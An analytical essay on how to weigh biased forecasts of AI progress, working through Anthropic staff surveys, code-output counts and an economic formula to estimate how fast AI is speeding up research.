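For AI, the test questions are the main difficulty. If all twenty concern language models, one unexpectedly good model can push most of the answers outside an expert's range, and Cooke's calculation will count this as many separate mistakes. A group that always predicts fast progress will also get high weights when progress is fast.

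Weighting forecasters by track record makes most sense for questions similar to ones already settled. A listener who wants to know next year's benchmark scores can reasonably give more weight to people who predicted last year's well. If she wants to know when AI will outdo people at most mental work, that record should change the weights only a little, since the 2022 tournament showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

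### Using a biased source through its changes

A listener who doesn't know how biased a group is may still be able to learn from changes in its forecasts. If the same people forecast 2033 last year and 2030 this year, and their bias was the same both times, the bias cancels when she subtracts one forecast from the other, so something else caused the three-year shift.

This works better for selection than for influence. A person's temperament changes slowly, so the bias that led someone to join an AI company last year is probably still there this year. A bias that comes from pay can change within days, as it apparently did at Google when the share price rose.

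A change in a group's average forecast can show that people changed their minds only if the group's members are the same. If a company has 1,000 employees who expect AI in 2032 and hires another 1,000 who expect it in 2028, the average moves from 2032 to 2030 although nobody has changed their mind.

Anthropic provides a real case. A staff survey in September 2025 put the speed-up from AI at 1.25 times with the Sonnet 4.5 model. About seven months later, the figure was 4 times with Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses these figures to estimate how fast AI is speeding up coding at AI companies. It tracks the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1), which rose twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date, and allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to about three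 and a half months.

The group accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that the trend holds unless this bias has grown significantly. Kokotajlo himself uses a more cautious doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think the trend is slower.

The argument holds for several kinds of constant bias, though not always with the same doubling time. The corrected figures in the table are calculated from three invented biases.

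| Constant bias | Corrected speed-up, first survey | Corrected speed-up, second survey | Doublings of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report twice the true extra speed | 1.125 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Staff add 0.2 to the true speed-up | 1.05 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Staff report 1.5 times the true speed-up | 0.83 | 2.67 | No figure, because AI was slowing staff down at first |

The doubling time stays the same only if staff exaggerate the extra speed by a fixed factor. The other two biases make the true rise look even steeper. The last one is more plausible than it may seem, because developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026) recalls this result in a personal analysis of Anthropic's code output.

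### What would break the trend

A constant bias cancels only if both surveys measured the same thing, and these two didn't. The AI Futures Project says the figure of 1.25 was a median among the 30 people who used Anthropic's coding tool the most. The figure of 4, from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a document describing the model's abilities and risks), is a geometric mean of answers from technical staff. It measures productivity, which is broader than coding speed, compared with having no AI at all.

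The choice of average can matter a lot when answers vary widely, as the card says they did. Suppose five people report speed-ups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.25, 2 and 6. Their median is 1.25, but their geometric mean is 1.8. If the first survey had looked like this, comparing geometric means would give a rise from 1.8 to 4, and the extra speed would have doubled every 3.7 months instead of every two. On the other hand, the heaviest users probably get more out of AI than their colleagues do, so choosing them may have raised the first figure and made the rise look smaller than it was. In another Anthropic survey, its engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity boost. If that means the starting point was 1.5, the doubling time is 2.7 months.

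The bias may also have grown. Anthropic surveyed staff about Mythos Preview within weeks of giving them access, when it was still a novelty. During that time, employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Staff who were too impressed by individual results may have been too impressed when they answered the survey as well.

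Comparing work with and without AI also gets harder as fewer people remember working without it. AI also lets people do things they would never have done by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who generate elaborate diagrams of a project's tasks, or redo its whole statistical method for a single check. Such work might take fifty times as long without AI and still be worth very little. A later survey by METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced.

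Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI was making research engineering about 1.75 times as fast. If that is right, staff were reporting four times the true extra speed. If the earlier figure of 1.25 was also accurate, the extra speed had still tripled in seven months, from 25% to 75%, doubling every 4.4 months. For there to have been no rise, the bias in staff reports would have had to grow from nothing to a twelvefold exaggeration. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that the speed-up rose, but poor evidence of how fast it rose.

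The sponsor's interest can also vary between documents. An AI company usually gains if its model looks powerful, but the system card for Mythos Preview was partly meant to show that the model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research. In it, Anthropic argued that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research estimates that a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. A reader who always adjusts the company's estimates downwards would have moved this one in the wrong direction.

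### A check that doesn't ask for opinions

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so Kwa uses a standard economic formula:

increase in a researcher's output = M^β

M is the factor by which code increases, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. When M is 8 and β is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.83. More general models, which vary how easily code can replace other work, give results within about 3% of that.

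The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first experiment, which measured this for only ten developers, those using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the simple formula gives 2.1. Kwa estimates about 2.5, not counting any help AI gives with other work, and notes that others at METR disagree.

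The code figures also give a second estimate of the trend. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. By Kwa's formula, researchers' output was 1.6, 2.4 and then 2.8 times the old level, so the gain over the old level doubled about every 3.6 months on average. That is close to the AI Futures Project's adjusted figure, although most of the rise came between the first two quarters. Padding could also have grown, but Kwa doubts that it explains much of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of the period.

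The survey and the line count agree, and their errors have different causes. Enthusiasm inflates survey answers without directly changing line counts, and the padding that inflates line counts doesn't necessarily affect survey answers. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a second survey of the same staff would provide.

### Two ways to discount too much

A listener can easily discount the same bias twice. Suppose that in the main example she moves the employees' forecast seven years later to correct for bias, then halves its weight for the same reason. The weight falls from 42% to 21%, and the combined estimate moves from 2041 to 2043. But the procedure had already lowered the weight through b, so halving it makes sense only if she has found a new reason to distrust the employees.

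Double counting can be harder to spot when forecasters have already done some of the discounting. An employee may say, "My instinct is 2028, but I know I work here, so call it 2031." Shifting his date by the full seven years would count his three-year correction twice. An outsider's forecast of 2045 may also already include a cautious reading of what the companies say. Anyone combining the forecasts should ask people how they arrived at their dates before adjusting them.

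Discounting checkable facts is also a mistake. "Our staff merged eight times as much code" and "AI will outdo people by 2029" may come from the same company, but they should not get the same weight. The employees' 42% applies to their judgement about the date. A count needs an independent audit instead, and once the audit confirms it, it needs no discount for who reported it.

People can still dispute what the count means. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic has also been closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts as AI agents spread through the company. Both can be counted, but strong demand for Anthropic's product would probably raise sales per salesperson even if the sales staff had no help from AI. A listener can accept the sales figures and still discount the claim that AI agents explain them.

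The company also chose which counts to publish. Discounting the published figures doesn't correct for this, because they may be accurate. She needs the missing information, such as how much of the new code survives for a year or how the staff survey worded its question.
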